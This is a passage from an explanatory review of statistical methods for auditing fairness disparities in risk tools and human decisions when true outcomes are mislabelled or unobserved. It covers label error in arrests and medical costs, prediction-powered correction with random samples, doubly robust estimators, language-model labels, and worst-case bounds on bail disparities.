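| 40% | 40 | 16 | 20% | 30% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 30% | 45% |

The algorithm would release 80 white defendants but only 40 Black defendants. The difference comes from the middle row, where all defendants have the same risk of offending but the algorithm would release every white defendant and detain every Black defendant. The risk-conditional disparity is therefore 40 points. But an auditor whose model also predicts arrests would find no disparity, because the algorithm applies the same cut-off to everyone's risk of arrest.

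The outcome-conditional disparity is more accurate here. Among defendants who would offend, the algorithm would release 24 of 36 white defendants (67%) and 8 of 36 Black defendants (22%). The auditor sees only those whom police arrest, and the algorithm would release 12 of 18 and 6 of 27 of them, which gives the same percentages. The measured gap among people without a new arrest is 36 points, close to the true gap of 37.5 points among non-offenders. This accuracy depends on police catching the same share of a group's offenders at every level of risk. If they caught a larger share of high-risk offenders, those arrested would no longer be representative of the group's offenders.

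In this example, label error hides a disparity against Black defendants. If police had arrested a smaller share of Black offenders than of white offenders, the error could have exaggerated the disparity instead. The direction of the error depends on the offence. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black Americans for drug crimes (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*).

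Researchers often turn to arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that these arrests are more meaningful but rarer, and so harder to predict. They also have a racial gap, but in the opposite direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed violent incidents known to police in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The figures were 36% and 19% for robbery, but 27% and 25% for rape. At those robbery rates, a Black defendant as likely to commit a robbery as a white defendant would have only about half the recorded risk.

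Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of simple-assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In the Nashville area, where 57% were Black, they made an arrest in 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. An auditor who used the national gap to correct one city's records could therefore make them less accurate.

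### How little label error can overturn a conclusion

Auditors rarely know how many offences are missing from their data, but they can calculate how many would have to be missing to change the result. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) do this under two simplifying assumptions that they call implausible in practice: police never arrest an innocent person, and only white offenders can escape arrest, so the records of Black defendants are complete. The second assumption can also be read as representing the extra share of white offenders who escape arrest compared with Black offenders, and the paper's supplement shows how to drop it.

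The share of white defendants who reoffend without an arrest is α. The method makes no assumption about which defendants they are, so its results are ranges. Take the false positive rate, the share of non-offenders whom a risk tool labels high-risk. If a is the share of white defendants who have no arrest but a high-risk label, and b is the share with no arrest, the true rate lies between

(a − α) / (b − α) and a / (b − α)

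The lower limit applies if the tool labelled every hidden offender high-risk, and the upper limit applies if it labelled none of them that way. Suppose 60 of 100 white defendants have no arrest and the tool labelled 15 of those 60 high-risk, for a recorded rate of 25%. If 10 of the 60 are hidden offenders, the true rate could be from 5 in 50 (10%) to 15 in 50 (30%).

The first of the two datasets, from Broward County, Florida, covered a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were calibrated across races, and many researchers attributed the gap in error rates to the groups' different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues set α to 0.12, which makes the two groups' reoffence rates equal. For most ways of distributing the hidden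 offenders, the gaps in error rates widened. The gap in missed offenders could shrink only if the tool was better at flagging offenders who escaped arrest than those the police caught, which they consider unlikely.

The evidence of calibration was also easy to overturn. With α at 0.04, COMPAS could fail a standard regression test of calibration, and at 0.07 it could fail however the hidden offenders were distributed. Another test compares the groups at each of the ten COMPAS scores. COMPAS could fail that test with 20 hidden offenders if they all had a score of 8, or with 30 if no more than 10% of the white offenders at any score could be hidden.

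The second dataset covered people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006. The researchers built a model and tested it on 55,031 offenders. In contrast to the first dataset, the model appeared to overstate white offenders' risk relative to Black offenders'. An α of 0.03 could make it calibrated. In the score-by-score test, this required 1,001 hidden offenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders.

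The numbers that changed the calibration results are small compared with the gaps in arrest rates for robbery or drugs. But each except the 0.07 is a minimum that is enough only if the hidden offenders have the scores that change the result most. Twenty hidden offenders scattered across the COMPAS scores would be much less likely to change it. The analysis therefore shows that a finding is fragile but does not show that it is false.

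*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to other fairness measures and to several kinds of error at once. Demographic parity, which doesn't use outcomes, was the most robust. Predictive parity, which compares outcomes among people with the same prediction, was the least robust. The paper also reviewed 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods and reported proxy outcomes in 69% of them.

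### Which features the model should use

Adding features to a model normally improves its predictions, or at least does no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when a model is trained on a proxy outcome, adding features can make its predictions of the true outcome worse.

Suppose two people each have three past arrests. Police catch half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, so the first has probably committed about six offences and the second about twelve. People's behaviour tends to move towards the average, so suppose they go on to commit eight and ten. Police will then arrest the first person about four times and the second two or three times. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who offends less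 often. Without that input, it would at least rate them equally.

The general rule is to drop a feature if its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike on the other features. The proof holds only if predictions are linear in that feature. An auditor can calculate the correlation with the proxy from the data but has to make an assumption about the correlation with the true outcome. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice to include every feature still holds.

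Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, but they had to simulate the offending. Leaving out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area improved predictions of offending when the simulation assumed that people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The results therefore show only which assumptions favour the model without that variable.

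A second test had data on the true outcome. Health systems were using predicted medical costs to choose patients for a programme of extra care, although white patients tend to incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients. One model predicted costs from 150 features, including past costs and demographics. Another used only the 128 features that described current health. It found more of the patients with serious needs at every programme size, and selected more Black patients.

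Both tests measured the quality of a risk model, not the error in an audit, but an auditor's model can go wrong in the same way. The result also complicates the case for including everything a judge may have used, because a neighbourhood variable can reduce the error from the judge's private information while increasing the error from arrests. An auditor who can't tell which effect is larger should report the disparity with and without that variable.

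### When the past decision changed the outcome

In the second form of label error, unlike with selective labels, everyone has a recorded outcome, but for some people it is the outcome after someone intervened. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, give the example of a school that uses a model to decide who needs a tutor. The model perfectly predicts who would fail an exam without tutoring. Tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. Judged by the exam results, the model appears to have wrongly flagged many boys and no girls.

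Lenders can create a similar error. Fawkes and colleagues note that a bank's interest rates affect whether borrowers repay. If the bank charges one group higher rates, that group will default more often, and the bank's records will seem to justify refusing more of the group's members.

For the school, the true outcome is what would happen without a tutor. Coston and colleagues tested the effect of equalising error rates on the recorded outcomes instead. They simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risks. An intervention cut the risk of anyone who received it by 90%, and it reached 71% of one group but only 40% of the other. They then applied a standard method that adjusts risk scores until the groups' error rates match. Here the false positive rate is the average score among people without the bad outcome, and the false negative rate is 1 minus the average score among people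 with it.

| Scores | Outcomes used | False negative rate, more-treated group | False negative rate, less-treated group | False positive rate, more-treated group | False positive rate, less-treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Recorded | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Original | Without intervention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted | Recorded | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
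| Adjusted | Without intervention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The original scores had equal error rates on outcomes without intervention. The adjustment removed a 2-point gap in error rates on recorded outcomes but created gaps of 6 and 4 points on outcomes without intervention. After the adjustment, people in the less-treated group who needed help had lower scores than equally needy people in the other group, so a school or agency that relied on the scores would add to the past inequality. The gap sizes depend on the simulation's settings, but Coston and colleagues also prove that equal error rates on recorded outcomes lead to equal error rates on outcomes without intervention only if several differences between the groups cancel exactly. They see no reason to expect this in practice.

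They also studied more than 30,000 calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the outcome was another call about the family within six months. A model trained on all the recorded outcomes underestimated the risk to children whose families the agency had investigated, because the investigations had reduced that risk. If the agency had used this model to choose half of the calls for investigation, it would have missed nearly half of the children it actually placed in foster care. A model trained to predict the risk if the agency did not investigate would have caught 73% of the children placed in foster care.

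The second model seemed badly calibrated by race when judged by the recorded outcomes, because the agency investigated Black families more often. It appeared well calibrated when Coston and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of past decisions. That result assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that no unmeasured factor influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

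The two forms of label error can also occur together. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) returned to the data on medical costs and found that the error rates of cost as a proxy for medical need depended on whether patients had been enrolled in the care programme. Among unenrolled patients, 37% of those without high needs had high costs, and 39% of those with high needs did not. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision leads to more spending. If 30% of each set of patients had high needs, 44% of the unenrolled patients and 71% of the enrolled ones would have high costs. Two equally sick racial groups would therefore seem to differ in need if doctors had enrolled them at different rates.

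In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, models that corrected for only one form of error remained unreliable. Their method corrects for both, but it needs the proxy's error rates under each decision. It also assumes unconfoundedness and that every kind of person has some chance of receiving either decision.

### Unfair decisions as measurement errors

Sometimes the records contain only decisions, not outcomes. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, treat the recorded decision as an error-prone measurement of the decision each person deserved. The deserved decision is how a fair decision-maker would have acted, so it differs from Y*, which is how the person would have behaved.

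No one observes the deserved decision, so the method relies on three assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded features, the share who deserve the favourable decision is the same in both groups.
- Unfairness runs in one direction. No one in the disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision they don't deserve, and no one in the advantaged group is refused one they do.
- Some recorded feature predicts what people deserve but has no effect on how often the decision-maker treats them unfairly.

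Suppose that feature is a good reference, and a bank approves loans at these rates:

| | No reference | Good reference |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30% | 45% |
| White applicants | 52% | 68% |

By assumption, the bank refuses the same share of deserving Black applicants with or without a reference, so the deserving share must be 1.5 times (45/30) as large among applicants with a reference. The bank also approves the same share of undeserving white applicants with or without a reference, so the undeserving share must be two-thirds (32/48) as large among those with a reference. Both ratios hold only if 60% of applicants with a reference and 40% of those without one deserve a loan. The bank therefore refused a quarter of the deserving Black applicants and approved a fifth of the undeserving white ones.

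All three assumptions are strong. The first requires accepting the recorded features as legitimate grounds for a decision, so the method would miss the harm from a diploma rule like Duke Power's if the company applied it equally to everyone. The second fails if, for example, some managers favour minority applicants. The third fails if a good reference makes a prejudiced loan officer less prejudiced. The data can't confirm the assumptions but can show that they are false, for instance if the bank approves Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same features.

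Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's 4,870 fictitious résumés, using the quality the experimenters had assigned to each résumé as the feature in the third assumption. They estimated that 1.6% of employers' decisions differed from the deserved one (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.4%). Most of these decisions were refusals of deserving applicants with Black-sounding names, and many were for sales representative jobs. Because employers could see the honours and extra skills that made a résumé good, the estimate relies on the assumption that these did not affect how much employers discriminated.

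In simulations where unfairness ran opposite to the assumed direction 10% of the time, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate of unfair decisions only about 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis under different assumed violation rates.

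## Correcting with a random sample of true outcomes

The simplest way to correct a prediction-based audit is to find the true outcomes for a random sample of people, measure the predictions' error on that sample, and adjust the estimate by that amount. This works even if the model is poor, as long as the sample is random. A random sample can be very hard to get when outcomes depend on the decision itself.

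### The corrected average

Suppose an auditor wants to know how common a disease is among a hospital's 100,000 patients. A model predicts an average rate of 24%. Clinicians then read 1,000 files drawn at random. In those files the average prediction is 25%, but 30% of the patients have the disease. The model is 5 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the hospital is 24 + 5, or 29%. In general:

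corrected average = average prediction over everyone + average of (Y\* − prediction) in the sample

Survey statisticians have long called this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to medians and regression coefficients, and proves that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever machine-learning model supplies the predictions.

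The estimate is right on average because a random sample has, on average, the same prediction error as the population, so adding the sample's error back cancels the model's. This works even if the model is useless. If it predicted 90% for every patient, the corrected estimate would be 90 + (30 − 90), or 30%, which is the rate among the patients whose files the clinicians read.

The argument holds only if the auditor trained the model on other data, because a model tends to make smaller errors on its training cases than on new ones. An auditor with no other data can train on half the labelled sample and measure the error on the other half, but then each label is used for only one of the two tasks. *Cross-prediction* uses every label for both. The auditor trains several models, each with a different part of the sample left out, and tests each model on the part left out. In experiments, *Cross-Prediction-Powered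 Inference* (2023) found that this gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than splitting the sample in half.

### From averages to disparities

The outcome-conditional disparity depends on three averages in each group: E[T], E[Y\*] and E[T Y\*]. The records give the first, and the formula above corrects the second. The third needs the same treatment, with each term multiplied by the decision:

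corrected E[T Y\*] = average of T × p(X) over everyone + average of T × (Y\* − p(X)) in the sample

In the earlier example, judges released 75% of white and 65% of Black defendants, and the audit used a model that knew only each defendant's group. The plug-in estimate of Δ, the weighted average of the gaps among defendants who would and would not commit misconduct, was 10 points, while the true value was 5.3. Suppose the auditor could somehow learn what a random sample of all defendants, including those detained, would do if released. Released white defendants commit misconduct at a rate of 24%, not the predicted 30%, so the correction for that group would be about 0.75 × (0.24 − 0.30), or −0.045. For Black defendants, it would be about 0.65 × (0.40 − 0.50), or −0.065.

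These are the average covariances that the plug-in estimate left out. Adding them gives release rates of 60% and 52% among defendants who would commit misconduct, a gap of 8 points. Among those who would behave well, the rates are 81% and 78%, a gap of 3.43 points. Since 40% of all defendants would commit misconduct, the weighted average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3.43, or about 5.3 points, which is the true Δ. A particular sample would give slightly different figures. Dividing one estimated average by another also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

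The risk-conditional disparity cannot be corrected as directly, because a label records whether someone had the outcome but not how likely the outcome was. The auditor therefore has no true value of R to compare with the prediction, but can use the random sample to train or recalibrate the risk model.

### Known and positive sampling probabilities

The auditor can sample some people at a higher rate than others. Clinicians might read one in five of the patient files that an algorithm flagged and one in fifty of the rest. Each error among the flagged patients then counts for five people, and each error among the others counts for fifty. These weights are right only if the auditor knows the sampling probabilities.

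Every file must also have a nonzero probability of being sampled. If one clinic refuses to share its files, the auditor can't learn about the model's errors there from other clinics' files, however many they supply. The same goes for a racial group missing from the sample.

Released defendants can't replace a random sample. A model trained on them has an average error of zero among them, so correcting the predictions with their outcomes would change nothing. In the example, the predictions would still be 6 and 10 points too low for the population.

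Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out that the corrected average is closely related to the doubly robust estimator, which is consistent if either its outcome model or its selection model is right. An auditor who draws the sample knows the selection model exactly, so the estimator is consistent even if the outcome model is wrong. If past decisions determined whose outcomes were observed, the auditor has to estimate the selection model too.

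### How many labels an audit needs

For n labelled people and a separate set of N unlabelled people, the variance of the corrected average is

Var(Y\* − p) / n + Var(p) / N

The second term is tiny when N is large. What matters is how much the outcomes vary around the predictions.

Suppose 30% of people have the outcome. The variance of Y\* is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the model explains half of this variance, the errors have a variance of 0.105. With 1,000 labels, the first term is 0.105 / 1,000, which equals 0.21 / 2,000, so 1,000 labels combined with the predictions give about the same precision as 2,000 labels alone. The 95% margin of error with 1,000 labels falls from 2.8 percentage points to 2.0.

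A model that explains half the variance is a strong one, though. It might have to assign 30% of people a risk of about 80% and everyone else a risk of about 9%, with both figures accurate. In the two-cell example, where the risks are 20% and 50%, even perfect knowledge of each defendant's category explains only a tenth of the variance, so 1,000 labels combined with predictions would give about the same precision as 1,110 labels alone.

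If the predictions are poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the labels alone. If the predictions were pure noise with a variance of 0.05, the errors would have a variance of 0.26, and 1,000 labels would give only as much precision as about 800 used alone. *PPI++* fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the labels. The auditor estimates the best weight from the data. When there are many unlabelled people, this weight is close to the slope from regressing outcomes on predictions. With a large sample, the weighted estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the labels alone.

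Measuring a disparity takes far more labels than measuring an average. Ji and colleagues give a figure of 96,000 labels for measuring a 5-point gap in true positive rates to within one point. Only a fifth of a fifth of those labels, 3,840, belong to true cases in the smaller group. If the algorithm detects 90% of those cases, the margin of error on that group's true positive rate is already 0.95 points, and the larger group adds a little more.

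Labelling equal numbers from each group would reduce the required number of labels to about 53,000. Accepting a margin of two points instead of one would divide either figure by four.

### Two methods built for fairness audits

Ji and colleagues filled in missing outcomes with the algorithm's recalibrated scores. Their Bayesian model assumes that the groups' calibration curves come from a common distribution, so labels from other groups help estimate the curve for a group with few labels. When each group's curve was estimated separately, the method occasionally made very large errors.

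The gains are largest when few labels are available. In one test on the Adult census data, Ji and colleagues estimated the gap in a random forest's accuracy between men and women. With 10 labels, the average error was 17.7 points using the labels alone and 4.8 points with recalibrated scores. With 1,000 labels, using the labels alone was more accurate, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 2.0, probably because the calibration curve had the wrong shape. They left open how to balance the bias from the curve against the random error of using few labels.

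Gao and Gronsbell avoid that bias with the remedy already described, a separate model for each group that includes the decision as an input. Their method, Infairness, fits these models to the labelled people, with the algorithm's score and other features such as age or insurance type as further inputs, and averages their predictions for the unlabelled people. It needs no separate correction step, and better models make the estimate more precise.

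They tried it in two medical audits:

| | Depression | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm reads | Hospital records | Chest X-rays |
| Groups compared | White and non-white patients | Women and men |
| Labelled patients | 872 | 500 |
| Unlabelled patients | 28,766 | 64,740 |
| Fall in variance, gap in true positive rates | At least 43.5% | 61% |
| Fall in variance, gap in false positive rates | At least 43.5% | 49% |

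These reductions are relative to using the labels alone. In the depression audit, 872 labels combined with predictions gave estimates as precise as at least 1,540 labels would have given alone. Even so, neither racial gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. The X-ray audit found a possible difference between women and men in true positive rates, but not in false positive rates.

The true gaps in these two populations are unknown, so the audits show that the intervals were narrower, not that they contained the true gaps. The evidence for accuracy comes from simulations with 400 labels, in which Infairness had little bias and its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time. In a harder test with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its intervals contained the true gap less often, as did those of the other methods.

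An auditor with only a few dozen labels has little choice but to use a method like Ji and colleagues' calibration curve, and should describe the result as rough. With several hundred labels, Infairness or the difference estimator is safer, because neither depends on a calibration curve having the right shape.

### Labels written by a language model

An auditor may have a language model read the files, since reading them by hand is slow. The model's answers are still predictions, so the auditor has to correct them like any others. The usual check is to read a sample of the cases the model flagged and calculate precision, the share that were flagged correctly.

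*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a case where this check would have passed but the conclusion was still badly wrong. The study measured the difference in pay between remote and other jobs in 35,618 LinkedIn postings. Every posting listed the outcome, pay, and a small language model predicted which jobs were remote. The closest parallel in a fairness audit is a model that predicts each person's group rather than their outcome.

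About 95% of the postings that the model flagged were remote according to their text. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and the missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. The model tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay gap was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction. On the logarithmic scale that Farahat uses, the two estimates are 0.086 and 0.14, an understatement of nearly 40%.

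Removing the false positives from the labels left the bias in place, but removing the misses eliminated it. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared, so most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed.

A precision check never samples unflagged cases. Farahat instead drew a sample of 650 flagged and unflagged postings at known rates, and applied the difference estimator within ten bands of similar jobs. The corrected estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 0.08 to 0.19, which just includes the uncorrected 0.086. The employers' own remote-work field gives 0.150, which is stronger evidence that 0.086 is too low.

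Misses are hard to find because they are scattered among a very large number of postings, and a simple random sample of 250 would contain about 18 of them. It is more efficient to take a small pilot sample first, then check the most postings in the categories that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. A category's contribution depends on both its size and how much the errors vary within it. Labelling more postings by machine doesn't help beyond a certain point, because the size of the human-checked sample limits the precision. Farahat estimates that an auditor would need to check about 1,500 postings with improved labels, or 2,100 to 3,000 with the original ones, to get a standard error of 0.03 on the pay gap among remote jobs.

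The study also shows that the "true" labels can be wrong. Of the jobs that the model flagged as remote but the employer had not, 86% were remote according to the text of the posting. A person and another language model checked postings, and they agreed on only 67% to 73% of them before settling their differences with a written rule. The person also seemed more inclined to call well-paid jobs remote when the salary was visible, although the sample was too small to be sure. In a fairness audit, the people who supply the labels should not see the audited decision or, where possible, the group of the person it concerns, because a correction based on biased labels would move the estimate towards the wrong answer.

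### When no one can supply the label

This correction works for outcomes that exist whether or not anyone has measured them, such as an untested patient's disease. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant or a refused applicant would have done, and an expert's opinion would be another prediction. To get true outcomes, someone has to release or approve a random sample of these people.

In lending, collecting a random sample of true outcomes could be fairly cheap, because the lender already has outcomes for the people it approves. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications from one group and approves 6,000, and 5,400 of those borrowers repay. Without further information, anywhere from none to all of the 4,000 refused applicants might have repaid, so the approval rate among creditworthy applicants is between 57% and 100%.

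Suppose the bank also lends to 200 of the 4,000 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 120 of them repay. Each of the 200 represents 20 refused applicants, so about 2,400 of the 4,000 would have repaid. The estimated approval rate among creditworthy applicants is then 5,400 out of 7,800, or 69%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 72%. These loans lead to 80 extra defaults. The bank could reduce that number by approving fewer of the riskiest applicants, as long as each had a known, nonzero chance of approval. But if that chance were one in a thousand, a single borrower would represent a thousand people, and the estimate would be very noisy.

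A South African consumer lender did something close to this in an experiment with the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, published in 2010. The lender approved a random subset of applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. Karlan and Zinman were studying how the loans affected borrowers, not whether the lender treated groups equally. The design would also give an auditor only part of the answer, because applicants whom the lender rejected outright had no chance of a loan.

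Random decisions are harder to defend elsewhere. A court that released defendants at random would free some whom a judge considered dangerous. Police officers need a reason to suspect that someone is armed before frisking them, so a random frisk would be unlawful. In these fields an auditor usually has to work with decisions officials have already made, or find cases where chance affected those decisions, such as when a rota determines which judge hears a case.

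## Correcting and bounding with past decision records

An auditor who can't order new decisions has to rely on records of past ones. If those records contain everything relevant that the decision-makers knew (unconfoundedness), and every kind of person had some chance of selection, the auditor can reweight the selected cases to stand in for a random sample. If relevant information is missing, the records alone give only a range of possible disparities.

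### The doubly robust estimator

To estimate each person's chance of selection, the auditor trains a second model to predict past decisions (D) from the recorded features. Let s(X) be the estimated chance of selection and p(X) the predicted outcome. Each person then gets a corrected outcome:

corrected outcome = p(X) + (D / s(X)) × (Y\* − p(X))

For people whom past decision-makers did not select, D is 0, so the corrected outcome is just the prediction. For the others, the formula adds the prediction error, multiplied by the number of similar people each one represents. The average corrected outcome in a group estimates E[Y\*], and the average of T times the corrected outcome estimates E[T Y\*]. The release rates follow from these two averages and E[T], as before. In an audit of the judges, auditors can estimate E[T Y\*] directly from the records, because T Y\* is the recorded outcome for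 released defendants and zero for detained ones.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same record and 50 of them would commit misconduct if released. Judges who know only the record release 50 of the 100, and 25 of those 50 commit misconduct.

- If the outcome model wrongly predicts 30%, it expects 15 offenders among the 50 released, which is 10 too few. Each released defendant represents two people, so the correction adds 20 to the predicted 30 and gives the right answer, 50.
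- If the outcome model is right but the selection model puts the chance of release at 25% instead of 50%, each error counts four times. But the errors sum to zero, so the answer is still 50.
- If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 30 + 4 × 10 = 70.

The doubly robust estimate is therefore correct if either model is correct. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors. If the outcome model predicts 45% and the selection model estimates a 45% chance of release, the doubly robust estimate is 50.6%, compared with 45% from the predictions alone and 55.6% from weighting alone.

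Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, use this estimator for an algorithm's error rates in each group. They include the algorithm's own output among the features in both models, since it may have influenced the past decisions. Their confidence intervals require both models to improve as the data grow, so one correct model is not enough. The models can improve fairly slowly, though. If sixteen times as much data halves each model's error, the product of their errors falls to a quarter, and so does the sampling noise.

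Mishler and colleagues tried the method on 5,278 defendants from the Broward County data on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Among people who would not reoffend if released before trial, they estimate that the tool labelled 43% of Black and 24% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who would reoffend, it labelled 30% of Black and 53% of white defendants low-risk. The data do not record pretrial release, so they used a rough proxy, counting anyone who left jail within three days as released. They could account for the judges' decisions using only the defendant's sex, age band, number of prior crimes and charge level, and they decline to draw firm conclusions about COMPAS.

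### People who were almost never selected

Suppose 1,000 defendants have records that give them a 1% chance of release, so judges release about ten of them. If one more of those ten commits misconduct, the estimated misconduct rate for all 1,000 rises by 10 percentage points. Small errors in the selection model also have large effects. If the model puts the chance of release at 0.5%, each prediction error counts 200 times instead of 100.

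The auditor can cap the weights, but this leaves part of the outcome model's error in place. With a cap of 20, the correction would remove only a fifth of the error for these defendants. If defendants have no chance of release, the auditor has no observed outcomes with which to correct their predictions, and must extrapolate entirely from other people.

Another option is to leave such people out. In the Allegheny County child-protection data, the useful outcomes came from calls that the agency did not investigate, so Mishler and colleagues dropped the roughly 20% of calls whose estimated chance of investigation was above 99%. Keeping those calls did not substantially change their results.

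Dropping these defendants made sense for a tool meant to help with uncertain cases, but it changes what an audit measures. If past judges detained almost everyone with a certain record, and that record is more common among Black defendants, leaving those defendants out could remove much of the disparity from the audit. An auditor should report what share of each group the analysis excludes.

### Small subgroups

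Estimating error rates for a small group is hard even when unconfoundedness holds. Suppose a hospital has 40 patients from one ethnic group and wants to know how often a risk model misses patients who would become seriously ill without treatment. If 30 went untreated and six of those became seriously ill, the estimate depends on those six people, and missing one more of them would raise it by 17 points.

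Auditors often respond by merging small groups. An audit of a COVID-19 risk model at a health system in the American Midwest had put every patient who was neither white nor Black into one category, which combined Asian and American Indian patients. To separate them, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, rewrite the group's error rate as a multiple of the overall one:

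group's miss rate = overall miss rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all true cases)

If the model misses 20% of true cases overall, and a group accounts for 4% of true cases but 6% of missed ones, the group's miss rate is 20% × 6/4, or 30%. The overall rate uses data from every group. The method estimates the two shares from predicted outcomes, so treated patients contribute too. It also needs the probability that a patient with given features belongs to the group. Because this probability involves neither outcomes nor risk scores, the auditor can estimate it partly from other patients' records, giving those records less weight if they fit the audited patients poorly.

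In simulations with 100 to 2,000 patients, the new estimates varied much less than those from the usual weighted method, which sometimes could not produce an estimate because there were too few cases. The outside records added little in most of these tests.

The method assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same risk whatever their group, which is a weakness in a fairness audit. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their simulated results held up when this assumption was false. But if the records capture one group's health less well, its members may be sicker than they appear in the records, and an auditor with six true cases is unlikely to notice.

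### Worst-case bounds

Double robustness protects against a badly chosen model but not against missing information. In the example where judges released 75% of white and 65% of Black defendants, an auditor who recorded only race could fit both models perfectly. The outcome model would match the released defendants' misconduct rates, 24% and 40%, so there would be no error among them to correct. The doubly robust estimate of Δ, the outcome-conditional disparity, would again be 10 points instead of the true 5.3.

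Without unconfoundedness, the auditor can still use the records to bound the disparity. Of every 100 white defendants, judges released 75, and 18 of those committed misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the 25 detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the white misconduct rate is between 18% and 43%. Of every 100 Black defendants, judges released 65, and 26 of those committed misconduct. Adding none or all of the 35 detained defendants puts the Black misconduct rate between 26% and 61%.

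Those two rates are the only unknowns, as Arnold and colleagues show, so with equal numbers in each group, any pair of rates gives one value of Δ:

| White misconduct rate | Black misconduct rate | Δ (positive = against Black defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% | +13.1 points |
| 18% | 61% | +4.2 points |
| 43% | 26% | +10.9 points |
| 43% | 61% | −0.4 points |
| 30% | 61% | −2.2 points |
| 30% (true rate) | 50% (true rate) | +5.3 points |

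The records alone therefore can't show which group the judges disadvantaged. Neither more cases nor a better model would narrow the ranges, because each range is as wide as the share of the group that judges detained. In the New York bail data, the ranges would be about 23 percentage points wide for white defendants and 31 for Black defendants.

The first four rows are the corners of the rectangle of possible rates. Checking only those would give a range from −0.4 to 13.1 points, which is too narrow. A higher white misconduct rate means that the judges released a smaller share of white offenders but a larger share of harmless white defendants. These changes move Δ in opposite directions, so it can fall and then rise. With the Black rate at 61%, Δ falls from 4.2 points to a minimum of −2.3 when the white rate is about 32%, then rises to −0.4. The maximum, 13.8 points, is also away from the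 corners, at rates of 18% and about 34%. The auditor should therefore search the whole rectangle, which takes only 936 calculations in steps of one percentage point.

The bounds on the two parts of Δ are much wider. The gap could be anywhere from −58 to 57 points among defendants who would commit misconduct, and from −30 to 47 points among those who would not. Their average has a narrower range because a pair of rates that makes one part large and positive tends to make the other negative.

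An audit of an algorithm's decisions has more unknowns. The records no longer give E[T Y\*], because the algorithm would release some of the people judges detained. The auditor then has to consider separately how many future offenders are among the detained people the algorithm would release and among those it would also detain.

### Limiting how different the unselected people can be

The negative values of Δ in the example require extreme assumptions, such as that every detained Black defendant would have committed misconduct if released, which gives −2.2 points. Rambachan and colleagues offer a compromise between unconfoundedness and the worst case. Among people with the same recorded features, let δ be the outcome rate for those not selected minus the rate for those selected. Unconfoundedness sets δ to zero, while the worst case allows any value that keeps the outcome rate between 0%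 and 100%. The auditor chooses limits on δ between these two extremes.

One way to set the limits is as a multiple, Γ, of the outcome rate among selected people. Suppose the auditor assumes that detained defendants are at least as risky as released ones with the same record, and at most Γ times as risky. In the bail example, this gives:

| Largest allowed Γ | White misconduct rate | Black misconduct rate | Range of Δ |
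|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unconfoundedness) | 24% | 40% | 10 points |
| 1.5 | 24% to 27% | 40% to 47% | 7 to 10 points |
| 2 | 24% to 30% | 40% to 54% | 3 to 10 points |
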